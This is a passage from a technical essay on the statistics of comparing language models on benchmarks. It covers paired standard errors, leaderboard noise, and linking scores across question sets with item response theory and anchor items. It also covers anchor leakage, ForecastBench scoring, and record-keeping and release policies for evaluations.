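Var(gap) = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n.

With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' results, the covariance is 0.5 × √(0.2016 × 0.2176) ≈ 0.105. The standard error falls to 2.0 points, and the 95% range runs from about 0 to 8. The 500 questions would then divide up like this:

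| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 297 | 63 |
| A wrong | 43 | 97 |

There are 97 questions that both models failed, compared with about 45 expected if their results were unrelated. They differ on 106 questions, of which A solved 63 and B solved 43. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, different patterns of results can produce the same average gap. If A had solved everything B solved plus 20 more questions, it would still lead by 4 points, but the standard error would be only 0.9 points.

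For a 4-point gap to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, the tester needs at least 1,007 questions per model if the models answer separate sets, or 504 if they answer the same set. If the true gap is exactly 4 points, about half of tests of this size will measure a smaller gap and miss the threshold. For an 80% chance of reaching it, the tester needs 2,057 questions per model with separate sets, or 1,029 with a shared set.

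Statisticians have long known all this, but reports on language models mostly left it out until recently. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the paired and unpaired formulas for these tests and recommends reporting the standard error of the gap. Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population, so the formulas apply to what NIST calls generalized accuracy.

### How strongly real models' results correlate

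The correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models question by question. On most tests, the variance of the gap between two models' scores on the same questions was about the same as the variance of one model's score. If both models have variance V, then 2V(1 − ρ) ≈ V, so the correlation ρ is about 0.5.

The correlation isn't higher partly because models answer at random to some extent. Two copies of one model have the same chance of solving each question, yet one may succeed where the other fails. Running each model several times and averaging the results reduces this randomness. Wang illustrates the effect with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

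| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Separate questions, averaged runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Shared questions, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Shared questions, averaged runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Averaging over repeated answers helps most when the models answer the same questions. If each model gets a different set, one set may be harder than the other, and repeated answers won't correct for that.

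Pairing can decide whether a result counts as significant. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), which describes AI agents that build benchmarks, tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 on 552 newly drawn tasks. GPT-5.5 led by 65.8% to 60.5%, a gap of 5.3 points with a 95% range of 1.6 to 8.9. If the models had answered separate sets of that size, the range would have been about −0.4 to 11. (The gap may owe something to technical failures. Runs without any output counted as failed, and GPT-5.4 had more of them, 10% against 7%. Among completed runs the gap is about 3.5 points.)

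The gain from pairing is sometimes smaller. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Pairing reduced the standard error of the gap between two models from about 1.6 points to 1.3, which implies a correlation of little more than a third. The models solved only 24% to 29% of the questions, so lucky guesses may have weakened the correlation.

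### Errors that more questions don't remove

If both sets of questions are random samples from the same population, the standard error of 2.9 points accounts for the possibility that one set happens to be harder. It doesn't account for a systematic difference in difficulty, which could arise if the test's makers changed their source of questions between versions.

Suppose A's version is 3 points harder than B's. A's expected score falls from 72% to 69%, so its expected lead shrinks from 4 points to 1.

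| Questions per model | Expected gap | Typical 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 point | −4.8 to 6.8 |
| 5,000 | 1 point | −0.8 to 2.8 |
| 50,000 | 1 point | 0.4 to 1.6 |

The range includes the true gap of 4 points with 500 questions but not with 5,000, so the larger test makes the tester more confident in a wrong answer. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found this pattern in Arena data, where scores varied with the choice of AI judge and the wording of its prompt. 95% ranges that ignored this variation contained the true value less often as the sample grew.

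Differences in the wording of the models' prompts can have the same effect. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, compared each model with itself, using different sets of prompt wordings and answer orders for the two sides. Pooling all the results produced a false winner 18.7% of the time. They therefore recommend giving every model the same set of prompt variants, chosen in advance.

An agent's score also depends on the computer it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. Giving two agents the same tasks doesn't correct for one having a faster machine. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since reset the time, processor and memory limits using Anthropic's method. It also repaired some tasks and removed saturated ones, which changes the test's difficulty,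 as LiveBench's updates do.

### Making separate sets comparable

The simplest protection is to write all the questions first and assign them at random. If the tester shuffles 1,000 questions and gives 500 to each model, the two sets can differ in difficulty only by chance, and the standard error of 2.9 points is correct. Arena similarly relies on random assignment when it turns votes into Bradley-Terry ratings. In an adaptive conversation, a tester can assign scenarios and auditors at random, but not the later messages.

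Balancing the sets by topic and difficulty gives a more precise comparison than a plain shuffle. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Model A solves 96% of the easy ones and 48% of the hard ones, while model B solves 84% and 52%, so their averages are still 72% and 68%. A plain shuffle might give model A 260 easy questions and model B only 240. If each model gets exactly 250 of each kind, the standard error of the difference falls from 2.9 to 2.6 points.

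Balancing also protects against a change in the share of hard questions. If three quarters were hard, the two models would tie at 60%, and B would lead if the share were any larger.

The tester needs to estimate difficulty before dividing the questions. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a paper on choosing small subsets of large benchmarks, uses the results of "probe" models that are not part of the comparison. The scores of ten such models predicted fairly well which questions would be hard for other models. Subsets matched on these predictions should therefore differ less in difficulty than random ones.

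The standard error should be larger when questions are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so one misreading may lead to several wrong answers. For an Anthropic model, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points if every question counted as independent, and 1.34 with a "clustered" formula that allows for correlation within each passage. On RACE-H, a test with far fewer questions per passage, the clustered formula raised the standard error by only 10%.

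In the running example, suppose the 500 questions come in groups of five, and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, which raises the standard error from 2.9 to 3.9 points for separate sets and from 2.0 to 2.7 for a shared one. Questions generated from one template form a group too. *EngTrace* (2025), a test made of generated engineering problems, therefore averages each model's results by template and compares the averages. The smallest gap it can detect with 80% probability is

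2.80 × s / √n,

where n is the number of templates and s is the standard deviation of the gap from one template to the next. Generating more problems from the same templates makes each average more precise, but it doesn't increase n.

When versions of a test differ in difficulty, the tester can spread each model's questions over several of them. Suppose the difficulty of versions varies with a standard deviation of 3 points. If each model gets one version of 500 questions, the standard error of the gap is

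√(2.9² + 2 × 3²) ≈ 5.1 points.

If each model instead gets 100 questions from each of five versions, the second term shrinks to a fifth and the standard error falls to about 3.5 points, with no extra questions. The versions have to be assigned at random, though, because averaging doesn't remove the bias if every version is harder than the last and A always gets the later ones.

### How often leaderboard gaps exceed the noise

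Many leads on public leaderboards are much smaller than 4 points. On LiveBench in December 2025, the gap between first and second place was 1.04 points. *Position* (Oh, 2026), a conference paper on claims that a model is "state of the art", compared every pair of the top 20 models on that leaderboard, using their scores on its 21 tasks. The difference was statistically significant in 94 of the 190 pairs.

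Under Oh's definition, a lead is fragile if it fails any of three checks. The leading model must win on more than 60% of the tasks, its average lead must be more than a fifth of the standard deviation of that lead across tasks, and removing up to a fifth of the tasks must not reverse the order. On LiveBench, 84 of the 190 leads were fragile. Across ten leaderboards, including ones for speech recognition and time series forecasting, the share of fragile leads ranged from 39% to 75%.

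A fragile lead may still be real, because a model that is slightly worse on most tasks but far better on a few can have the higher average. Oh's tests also treat each task as a single observation, so they are better for checking whether a lead would carry over to other kinds of task than for checking whether it exceeds the noise from sampling questions.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, resampled the individual questions instead. For SWE-bench Verified, they drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random, ranked all 173 entries on them, and repeated this 5,000 times. The two entries that tied for first on the full 500 tasks, at 79.2%, each came first in only about 30% of the draws. The test could not clearly rank the 13 entries in the leading group. On 12 of the 14 benchmarks they studied, the leading group had two or more models that could not be clearly ranked.

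They also estimate that luck adds 0.9 points to the leaders' scores, just as it inflates the best score among many variants of one model. In 2025 the record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, seven of them by less than 0.9 points.

The sizes of the leading groups are approximate. A ranking based on 268 tasks is noisier than one based on 500, which makes the groups too large. But Xu and colleagues used 80% ranges for the ranks, and 95% ranges would enlarge the SWE-bench group from 13 entries to 24. The number of questions also affects group size. One of 81 models led clearly on 318 LiveBench questions from April 2025, but 19 models shared the top group on the 50 questions that tested instruction following.

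Comparing many models also produces more false alarms. Among the six small models that Mandujano Reyes tested, 5 of the 15 gaps between pairs looked significant when tested one at a time, but only 3 did after a correction for the number of comparisons.

Even a small test can separate most of the models it compares. *APEX-Accounting* compares nine models on about 160 shared tasks, and 34 of the 36 gaps between pairs of models remain significant after a correction of this kind. The two exceptions are between neighbours in the ranking. One is a gap of 1.2 points, and its 95% range implies a standard error of about 2 points, as small as the one for 500 shared questions in the running example. The standard error is probably this small because the models get partial credit for each task and the scores combine several runs. The models also differ more in ability than the leaders on many other tests,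 which makes the gaps easier to detect.

### What a shared fresh set keeps

Fresh questions don't make a comparison less precise if every model gets the same ones, although the advice in *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* to use fixed tests for rigorous comparison suggests that they do. The covariance comes from two models answering the same questions, however old those questions are.

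Sharing also saves questions, which matters when each one is new. To put the 4-point gap at 1.96 standard errors, separate sets take 2 × 1,007 = 2,014 new questions, four times as many as the 504 in a shared set. The table shows what the tester can do with a smaller supply:

| Design | New questions | Answers to collect | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sets of 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 points |
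| One shared set of 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 2.0 points |
| One shared set of 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.4 points |

A shared fresh set prevents only direct comparison with earlier results. As with dated tests, the tester can still make that comparison by running the older model on the new questions, if the model is still available. Otherwise, the tester has to use its old score. In the running example, the comparison then has a standard error of at least 2.9 points, and any difference in difficulty between the two versions adds further error.

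## Putting scores from different questions on one scale

Scores from different versions of a test can be compared if the tester knows how much harder one version was. Linking estimates that difference and uses it to convert the scores to a common scale.

Without it, a model's score can change even though the model hasn't. This has happened with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several benchmarks. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, rebuilt the index's history from archived web pages. The index has had three named versions since 2024, and Artificial Analysis has re-based it at least five more times without changing the name. When they compared the same models' scores before and after a re-base, the median ratios of new to old scores were between 0.56 and 0.88. At a ratio of 0.56, a score of 50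 becomes 28.

### Rerunning old models

The simplest remedy, as with dated tests, is to run an old model on the new questions. This also gives a rough way to convert other old models' scores. If the old model scored 70% on 500 old questions and 62% on 500 new ones, the new version seems to be 8 points harder. That estimate has a standard error of about 3 points, and the correction can't be right for every model, since it would convert a score of 96% on the new version to 104% on the old one.

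Converting by a ratio has a similar problem. Suppose one old model falls from 50 to 30 points after a re-base and another from 20 to 16. A new model with 36 points would convert to 60 on the old index using the first model's ratio, but 45 using the second's. Zhang and colleagues therefore chain-linked the index, as statisticians do with price indices. They used all the models at once, in a regression that gives each model one fixed level and each date its own adjustment.

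Most models can be rerun only for a limited time. Zhang and colleagues found that developers stop serving a version after a median of sixteen months. Open-weight models can be rerun for longer because anyone who has kept the weights can run them.

### Subtracting each question's difficulty

When nobody can rerun the old forecasters or models, a tester can estimate how hard each question was and adjust the scores for it. The Forecasting Research Institute does this in ForecastBench, its benchmark for predictions of real events. Every two weeks the institute releases 500 new yes-or-no questions. Half come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket ("market questions"), and a program generates the other half from data series such as share prices ("dataset questions").

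A forecaster who gives an event the probability f gets a Brier score of (f − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. These scores depend heavily on the questions. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variance in seven models' Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. The second figure is uncertain with only seven models, but a forecaster who got easy questions would still have a large advantage.

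Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that ForecastBench began with plain Brier scores and switched when forecasters no longer answered the same questions. It now subtracts the question's difficulty, γ, from each score. For a market question on the main leaderboard, γ is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. For a dataset question, γ comes from a regression that splits each score into a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question.

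Suppose one forecaster gives 90% to an event that the market put at 95%, another gives 60% to an event that the market put at 50%, and both events happen. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.16, so the first forecaster looks far better. Subtracting the market's squared errors, 0.0025 and 0.25, gives 0.0075 and −0.09, so only the second forecaster beat the market.

Since March 2026, ForecastBench has converted the result to an index on which higher is better. From the description in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the formula is

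index = 100 × (1 − √(mean of (Brier score − γ) + C)),

where C is the average difficulty of the reference questions. If the sum under the root is negative, it counts as zero. The index is separate for market and dataset questions, and the overall score is the average of the two.

The human comparison group is made up of superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that the best AI system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from them (p = 0.41). It ranked above them on market questions.

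However, the superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and the AI systems answered later ones. Even GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shared no questions with them, so Bastani and colleagues describe its comparison with the superforecasters as fully extrapolated through intermediate models. For market questions, market prices connect the two periods because every question has one. But if markets have become more accurate since 2024, matching them now takes more skill. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that the extrapolation grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

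The published index can also change while the forecasts stay the same. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) recomputed the market scores from ForecastBench's code and data. The superforecasters' average after subtracting γ has stayed at −0.0173, a little better than the market, but their index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because newly resolved questions raised C from about 0.056 to 0.077. A reader who compared an AI system's August index with the superforecasters' April index would have given the superforecasters almost 5 points too many. Comparing indexes from the same day avoids this problem, as does comparing averages before C is added.

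Subtracting γ also assumes that a harder question raises every forecaster's error as much as the market's. Dominus found that when the market's squared error is 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's is only about 0.067 higher. The average forecaster's adjusted score therefore improves by 0.033 on such a question, nearly twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. Forecasters who happen to get hard questions receive too much credit. The superforecasters apparently didn't benefit, since correcting for their mix of questions changed their average only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

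A good market score doesn't necessarily show independent judgment either, because the forecasters receive a market price from ten days before the deadline. Submitting that price unchanged would have earned an index of 70.9 in August. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than that price, and none scored significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

### The Rasch model and anchor items

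Item response theory, which testing organisations developed for people, estimates difficulty and ability together. Its advantage over a plain average, as Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, explains, is that it doesn't treat all items as equally hard. The simplest version is the Rasch model, the formula used earlier to work out how difficult an item should be:

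P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

Ability θ and difficulty b are measured in logits. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of passing is 50%, and raising ability by 0.4 logits makes it about 60%. Near 0% or 100%, the same 0.4 logits changes the percentage much less, so a correction in logits never pushes a score above 100%.

The predictions depend only on the difference between ability θ and difficulty b, so adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty would leave them unchanged. The scale therefore needs a zero point, and a common choice is to set the average ability of the tested models to zero. But then the zero point moves whenever a stronger group of models is tested, so estimates from separate calibrations are not comparable.

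Anchor items solve this. Suppose 20 items appear in both versions of a test, and their average difficulty is 0.0 in the old calibration and −0.4 in the new one. The questions haven't changed. They look easier because the new group of models is better, so the tester adds 0.4 to every new estimate:

| | New calibration | On the old scale |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the anchors | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| A new question | 0.7 | 1.1 |
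| A new model | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Without a common scale, an old model with an ability of 1.2 would have looked better than the new model, which has an ability of 1.0. On the common scale, the new model is ahead. It would pass the new question about 57% of the time, compared with about 52% for the old model, which has never answered that question.

The 0.4 is itself an estimate. If the change in difficulty has a standard deviation of 0.4 across the 20 anchors, the standard error of the link is 0.4 / √20 ≈ 0.09 logits, or about 2 percentage points near a 50% pass rate. This error shifts all the new models' logit scores equally, so it doesn't affect comparisons among them, and testing more new models doesn't reduce it.

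### Adding questions for models outside the old range

Anchors that every new model passes can't show how good those models are. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) propose Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which keeps a set of anchors and looks for new items only when a model is too strong or too weak for those anchors. They built separate scales for refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, following instructions with constraints, and resisting a user who pushes a false claim.

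Each item combines a plain request with up to three "skills" that make it harder, such as a role-play story or a limit on length. Nine open-weight reference models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, attempted each candidate item 40 times. An item became an anchor if at least one model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time. The researchers then fitted the Rasch model and fixed the anchors' difficulties.

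A new model first takes a short adaptive test, in which software keeps choosing the anchor that is most informative at the current estimate of the model's ability. If the estimate falls outside the range of the reference models, a search program combines requests and skills into new items and tries them on the new model. It rewards each combination with

r = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|,

where p is the share of attempts that the model passes. The reward is 1 at a pass rate of 50% and 0 at 0% or 100%. Once the program has about 50 suitable items, the nine reference models attempt each of them 40 times. Since their abilities are already known, their results place the new items on the old scale, and the new model's ability can then be estimated again.

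Wang and colleagues tested the scale's stability by removing each reference model in turn and recalculating all the difficulties. They also tested five models from other developers and compared the estimates from the short adaptive test with those from all the anchors. The last two columns of the table give the average gap between the two estimates before the search for new items.

| Behaviour | Anchors | Lowest rank correlation of difficulties | Median change in difficulty | Largest change in a removed model's ability | Gap, models inside the range | Gap, models outside the range |
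|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 293 | 0.992 | 0.115 | 0.034 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| Answering harmless requests | 299 | 0.978 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Following constraints | 183 | 0.988 | 0.123 | 0.045 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Resisting false claims | 416 | 0.988 | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.23 | 0.71 |

The abilities and the order of the items barely depend on any one reference model. Individual items are less stable, and 5% of them moved by more than 0.34 to 0.52 logits. The typical changes were 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as chance would produce if the Rasch model were exactly right, so the choice of reference models matters somewhat.

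Errors were larger for models outside the reference range, except in following constraints, where the only such model was close to the edge. The most extreme case was Falcon-H1R-7B in refusing harmful requests, where the reference models' abilities run from −0.76 to 1.05. Falcon's estimated ability was 4.91 on the short test and 3.60 on the full set of anchors. Adding new items changed these estimates to 3.12 and 3.28.

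The new items helped in most cases but not all. In the six cases where Wang and colleagues completed this step, the average gap between the estimate from the short test and the one from all the anchors fell from 0.68 to 0.31 logits. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus on resisting false claims, the two estimates were still 2.35 and 2.96. Their reported standard errors were only 0.04 and 0.02, but these were calculated as if the item difficulties were known exactly, so they greatly understate the uncertainty. The short test had originally put this model at 1.78, inside the reference range, while the full set of anchors put it at 3.13, well outside it, so a tester who relied on the short test alone might not have started the search.

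Part of the problem is that the new items are calibrated on much weaker models. If an item has a difficulty of 3.3, the best reference model should pass it about 4 times in 40 and the weakest less than once, so the difficulty estimate depends on very few passes. A tester who expects to test stronger models would do better to add stronger reference models.

### Larger item banks and whole benchmarks

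Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, also give each model different questions, but choose them from existing benchmarks. They used the results of 102 language models to estimate two properties of every question: its difficulty b and its discrimination a, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The chance of success is then

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)).

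At a pass rate of 50%, a question with discrimination a = 2 is as informative as four questions with a = 1. Many of the questions with low discrimination had wrong answer keys, so the selection automatically avoids them.

Hofmann and colleagues tested Fluid Benchmarking on intermediate versions of six models, saved during training. They used scores on one benchmark to predict how these versions would rank on a related one. With 10 questions per benchmark, the predicted rank was off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for an earlier selection method. With 143 questions, Fluid Benchmarking was almost no better than another method (8.6 places compared with 8.7). It makes scores on different questions comparable and needs fewer questions, but the questions are old and may have leaked.

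The panel of 102 models covers a wider range of strengths and weaknesses than the nine in Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. The 40 attempts per item measure those nine models precisely but don't make them more representative. But a new test rarely has results from 102 models.

*Growing Pains* (Habba and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach, which Wang and colleagues name as a direct precursor. It keeps the anchors' parameters fixed and estimates only those of new models and datasets, on several ability scales at once. In the example with 20 anchors, the tester would hold the anchors' difficulties at their old values from the start, so the new question's difficulty would come out at 1.1 with no need to add 0.4 afterwards.

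A tester who has only total scores can treat each benchmark as one large item. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula for a score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α measures how quickly scores rise with capability. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of commonsense reasoning, to 0 and its α to 1.

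Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs have a score. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models took both of their tests. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. No single benchmark could measure all of this progress, because the old ones are too easy for GPT-5 and the newest are too hard for GPT-4. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet done well. Many of the scores come from outside sources that tested models in different ways, and linking the scores doesn't remove those differences or any contamination in the original results.

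Zhang and colleagues used a similar method to repair the re-based index. They returned to the individual benchmarks behind it and treated a benchmark as a new item whenever most models' scores on it changed between two captures. Models tested in several periods connect the items. For example, GPT-4o from May 2024 has scores on 17 items from 2024 to 2026. The resulting scale and the simpler chain-linked index ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), so the simpler method would have been good enough for ranking models here.

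### When anchors leak

Anchor questions have to appear more than once, which gives them time to get into training data. In the example with 20 anchors, the new models' better abilities made the anchors look 0.4 logits easier. Suppose the new models had also trained on the anchors, making the questions look another 0.5 logits easier. The anchors would then look 0.9 logits easier on average, and the tester would add 0.9 to every new estimate instead of 0.4. Each new model would seem 0.5 logits better than it is, which is about 12 percentage points near a 50% pass rate. Even a new model that had never seen the anchors would be overrated by this much, because all the new models get the same correction.

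A leak is easier to find when it affects only a few anchors. If 5 of the 20 anchors leaked and each looks 2 logits easier, the average still moves by 0.5 logits, but the other 15 show the correct change. The tester can drop the 5 outliers or use the median. If all 20 leaked to a similar extent, the tester can't distinguish the leak from a real improvement using the anchors alone.

To check whether the anchors have leaked into training data, a tester can take an open-weight model that predates the anchors' publication and run it on both the anchors and the new questions. The gap between its two scores shows how much harder the new questions are for a model trained on neither set. If the gap is 0.5 logits wider for the new models, the anchors have probably leaked.

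Another option is to use each anchor in only two consecutive versions. The first and second versions share one set, the second and third share another, and so on. This limits each anchor's exposure, but the errors of the links accumulate. If each link has a standard error of 0.09 logits and the errors are independent, comparing the first version with the fifth takes four links, so the standard error is √4 × 0.09 = 0.18 logits.

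Old models can also replace anchor questions. If the same open-weight models answer both the old questions and the new ones, their results link the two versions, and no question has to be reused. The models can't learn the new questions because their weights are fixed. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation calibrates its additional items this way, and its results for Falcon show that the approach works only if the old models are good enough to pass some of the new questions.

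ForecastBench reuses types of question, though not questions whose answers are known. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) that the dataset questions were new to the superforecasters in 2024, while AI developers now know the sources and formats and can prepare for them. Subtracting question difficulty from scores doesn't correct for that preparation.

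### Models with different strengths

All these methods except Habba and colleagues' use one number for a model's ability on each scale. Suppose model A has an ability of 1.5 in coding and 0.5 in understanding images, and model B has the reverse. On a test split equally between the two skills, both models average 1.0 and are about equally good. If three quarters of the next version is coding, A's average rises to 1.25 and B's falls to 0.75, so no single correction applied to both models can undo the changes.

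Real models do differ in this way. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than their overall capability predicts, and worse on GeoBench, a test with images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. If the anchors are mostly coding problems and the new group includes more Claude models, the link will make the whole new group look too good.

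Separate scales for separate skills reduce the problem. In Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, Falcon is far above the reference models at refusing harmful requests but far below them at answering harmless ones (−2.2). It refuses a lot of requests, which one combined scale would have hidden. Hofmann and colleagues likewise got better results with a separate scale for each benchmark than with a single scale for all six. But each scale needs its own anchors, so using more scales exposes more anchors.

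Items that a program finds by testing one model can be unfair to that model even on a narrow scale. Wang and colleagues also tried their search on the nine reference models. For a small DeepSeek model, the program looked for harmful requests that the model would refuse about half the time, but the fitted difficulties of the requests it found predicted a refusal rate of 83%. The search had probably found this model's particular weaknesses, as human writers do when they write questions against a chosen model. In most other cases the predicted rate was close to a half.

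### How the Duolingo English Test renews its questions

Testing programmes for people have the same problem, since test takers share questions. The Duolingo English Test, an online language exam, uses AI to generate many of its questions. It predicts their difficulty from their content, so a question can enter the exam with little or no trial. A statistical model corrects the prediction as answers come in, but the estimate stays close to the prediction when a question has few answers.

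Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, describe how Duolingo can combine separate quarterly calibrations without reanalysing all the old data. Each quarter has tens of thousands of questions and hundreds of thousands of test takers. The link stretches the scale as well as shifting it:

ability on the common scale = A × ability in this quarter + B.

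In the example with 20 anchors, A was 1 and B was 0.4. Duolingo's procedure first drops anchors whose difficulty estimates haven't stabilized. It then makes a provisional link, removes the 10% of anchors that fit worst, and repeats these two steps up to five times. The final calculation gives more weight to anchors with many answers and limits the influence of any anchors that still fit badly.

Over four quarters, the difficulties had a correlation of 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all the data. The average abilities of each quarter's test takers differed by at most 0.08 units. The method's uncertainty estimates were 2% to 9% too low, depending on the parameter and the number of answers. This is good evidence that Duolingo can update its scale with little computation, but weaker evidence that the anchors kept their difficulty, because the single analysis used the same questions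 and the same leaks would distort its results.

AI testers can copy the gradual renewal and the screening of anchors, but they have data from far fewer test takers. A leaked question also does more damage, because a developer who trains on it may raise the scores of a whole family of models, whereas a person who memorises it distorts only one set of answers. Those models may also be a large part of the group used to set the scale.

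## Reproducing a result and paying for new questions

Other people can check a score on fresh questions only if the tester kept the right records. The records they need depend on whether they want to rerun the test, replicate it with new questions or audit the published result.

### What a tester has to keep

A rerun or an audit requires the original questions. A replication instead requires a description of how the tester made or collected them, with enough detail for someone else to produce more.

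| Record | Rerun | Replication | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answer keys | Needed (or the seed and exact code) | Not needed | Needed |
| Sources, filters, generator code and any model that wrote questions | Not needed if the questions are saved | Needed | Needed to check the selection |
| Model version, provider, date, prompts, settings | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Full transcripts, with tool results | Help explain a different score | Not needed | Needed |
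| Judge's version, prompt and settings | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Judge's individual decisions | Help explain a different score | Not needed | Needed |

An adaptive test needs the same records for the auditor model as for the judge. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) adds small rules that are easy to forget, such as those for scoring an attempt that runs out of time, retrying after a technical failure and setting how many runs go into the score.

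Scoring rules also change. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026 the human baseline for each level of its games changed from the second-best person to the median person. A model's March and May scores therefore follow different rules. To rescore the March result, a tester would need the full record of play, not just the total score.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. In CORE-Bench Hard, agents reproduce the results of 45 scientific papers. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared format and public store for evaluation records, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 42.2% with the CORE-Agent program. On Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for agents, the same model scores 77.8% with Claude Code, and 95.5% after the researchers corrected grading errors by hand. That correction changed the result for about eight papers and required more information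 than the total score.

### Withdrawn models and private prompts

Programmers can usually repair outdated software. For example, the code White and colleagues published for LiveBench breaks on versions of Python after 3.10, and another programmer has adapted it. But when a company withdraws a commercial model, nobody else has a copy, so testers can't rerun it or try it on new questions. They can only audit the answers they saved.

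Adaptive audits are most at risk from model withdrawals because they often use three commercial models, as target, auditor and judge. Zhang, Zhang and Xu found that models stayed available for a median of sixteen months. If all three in an audit were new at the time, and developers withdraw them independently, the chance that all three are still available after sixteen months is 0.5³, or one in eight.

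A provider can also change a model without changing its name. Cruz and Aji would admit commercial models to their proposed contest if the developer commits to a version beforehand, but outsiders would have to trust that the developer used that version. In their sample rules, developers of closed models release only summary logs, which would rule out a full audit.

Privacy can prevent an audit even when the model is still available. For example, some items in HELM-Medical, a set of medical tests, can't be released because of health data rules. A tester with private prompts can still publish each model's result on each item under a coded identifier. Outsiders can then recompute the averages and the standard errors of the gaps between models, but only someone with permission to read the prompts can check whether the judge was right.

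### Four release policies

| Policy | Who can check the result | When the questions can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Anyone, immediately | Immediately |
| Publish after a delay | Anyone, after the delay | To providers during testing, to everyone on publication |
| Publish a fingerprint first | Only the tester until release, then anyone | To providers during testing, to everyone on release |
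| Keep secret | The owner and any auditors it admits | To providers during testing |

The delay can be short, like LiveBench's one month. Cruz and Aji propose a contest in which the organisers keep the tasks sealed until every developer has submitted a final model, then publish the tasks and the scoring code. The organisers also keep the types of task secret, so developers can't practise for them. Each developer submits only one model, so they can't inflate their scores by choosing the best of many variants, as happens on Arena. Once the tasks are published, they become an ordinary fixed test.

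Princeton University publishes its agents' full transcripts in encrypted files and offers the decryption script on the same page. The encryption prevents web crawlers from collecting the answers by accident but doesn't stop a developer who wants them.

A cryptographic fingerprint lets a tester prove later that the questions haven't changed. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines the underlying tool, a commitment, as

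com = Commit(m; ρ),

where m is the content and ρ is a random number. The commitment must be hiding, so that nobody can learn m from com, and binding, so that its author can't find different content with the same com. The tester publishes com before the test and releases m and ρ afterwards. Anyone can then recompute com and compare.

The random number ρ matters when the content is easy to guess. An answer key for ten four-option questions has only 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible versions. Without it, an outsider could compute the fingerprint of each version and find the match within seconds.

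*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), a test of medical physics calculations, combines a fingerprint with a question generator. The generator's code is public, but it makes the test questions from a secret 32-byte key. Nusrat published a fingerprint of the questions' parameters and will score other people's models on request. If the questions leak, a new key can be used to generate a new set.

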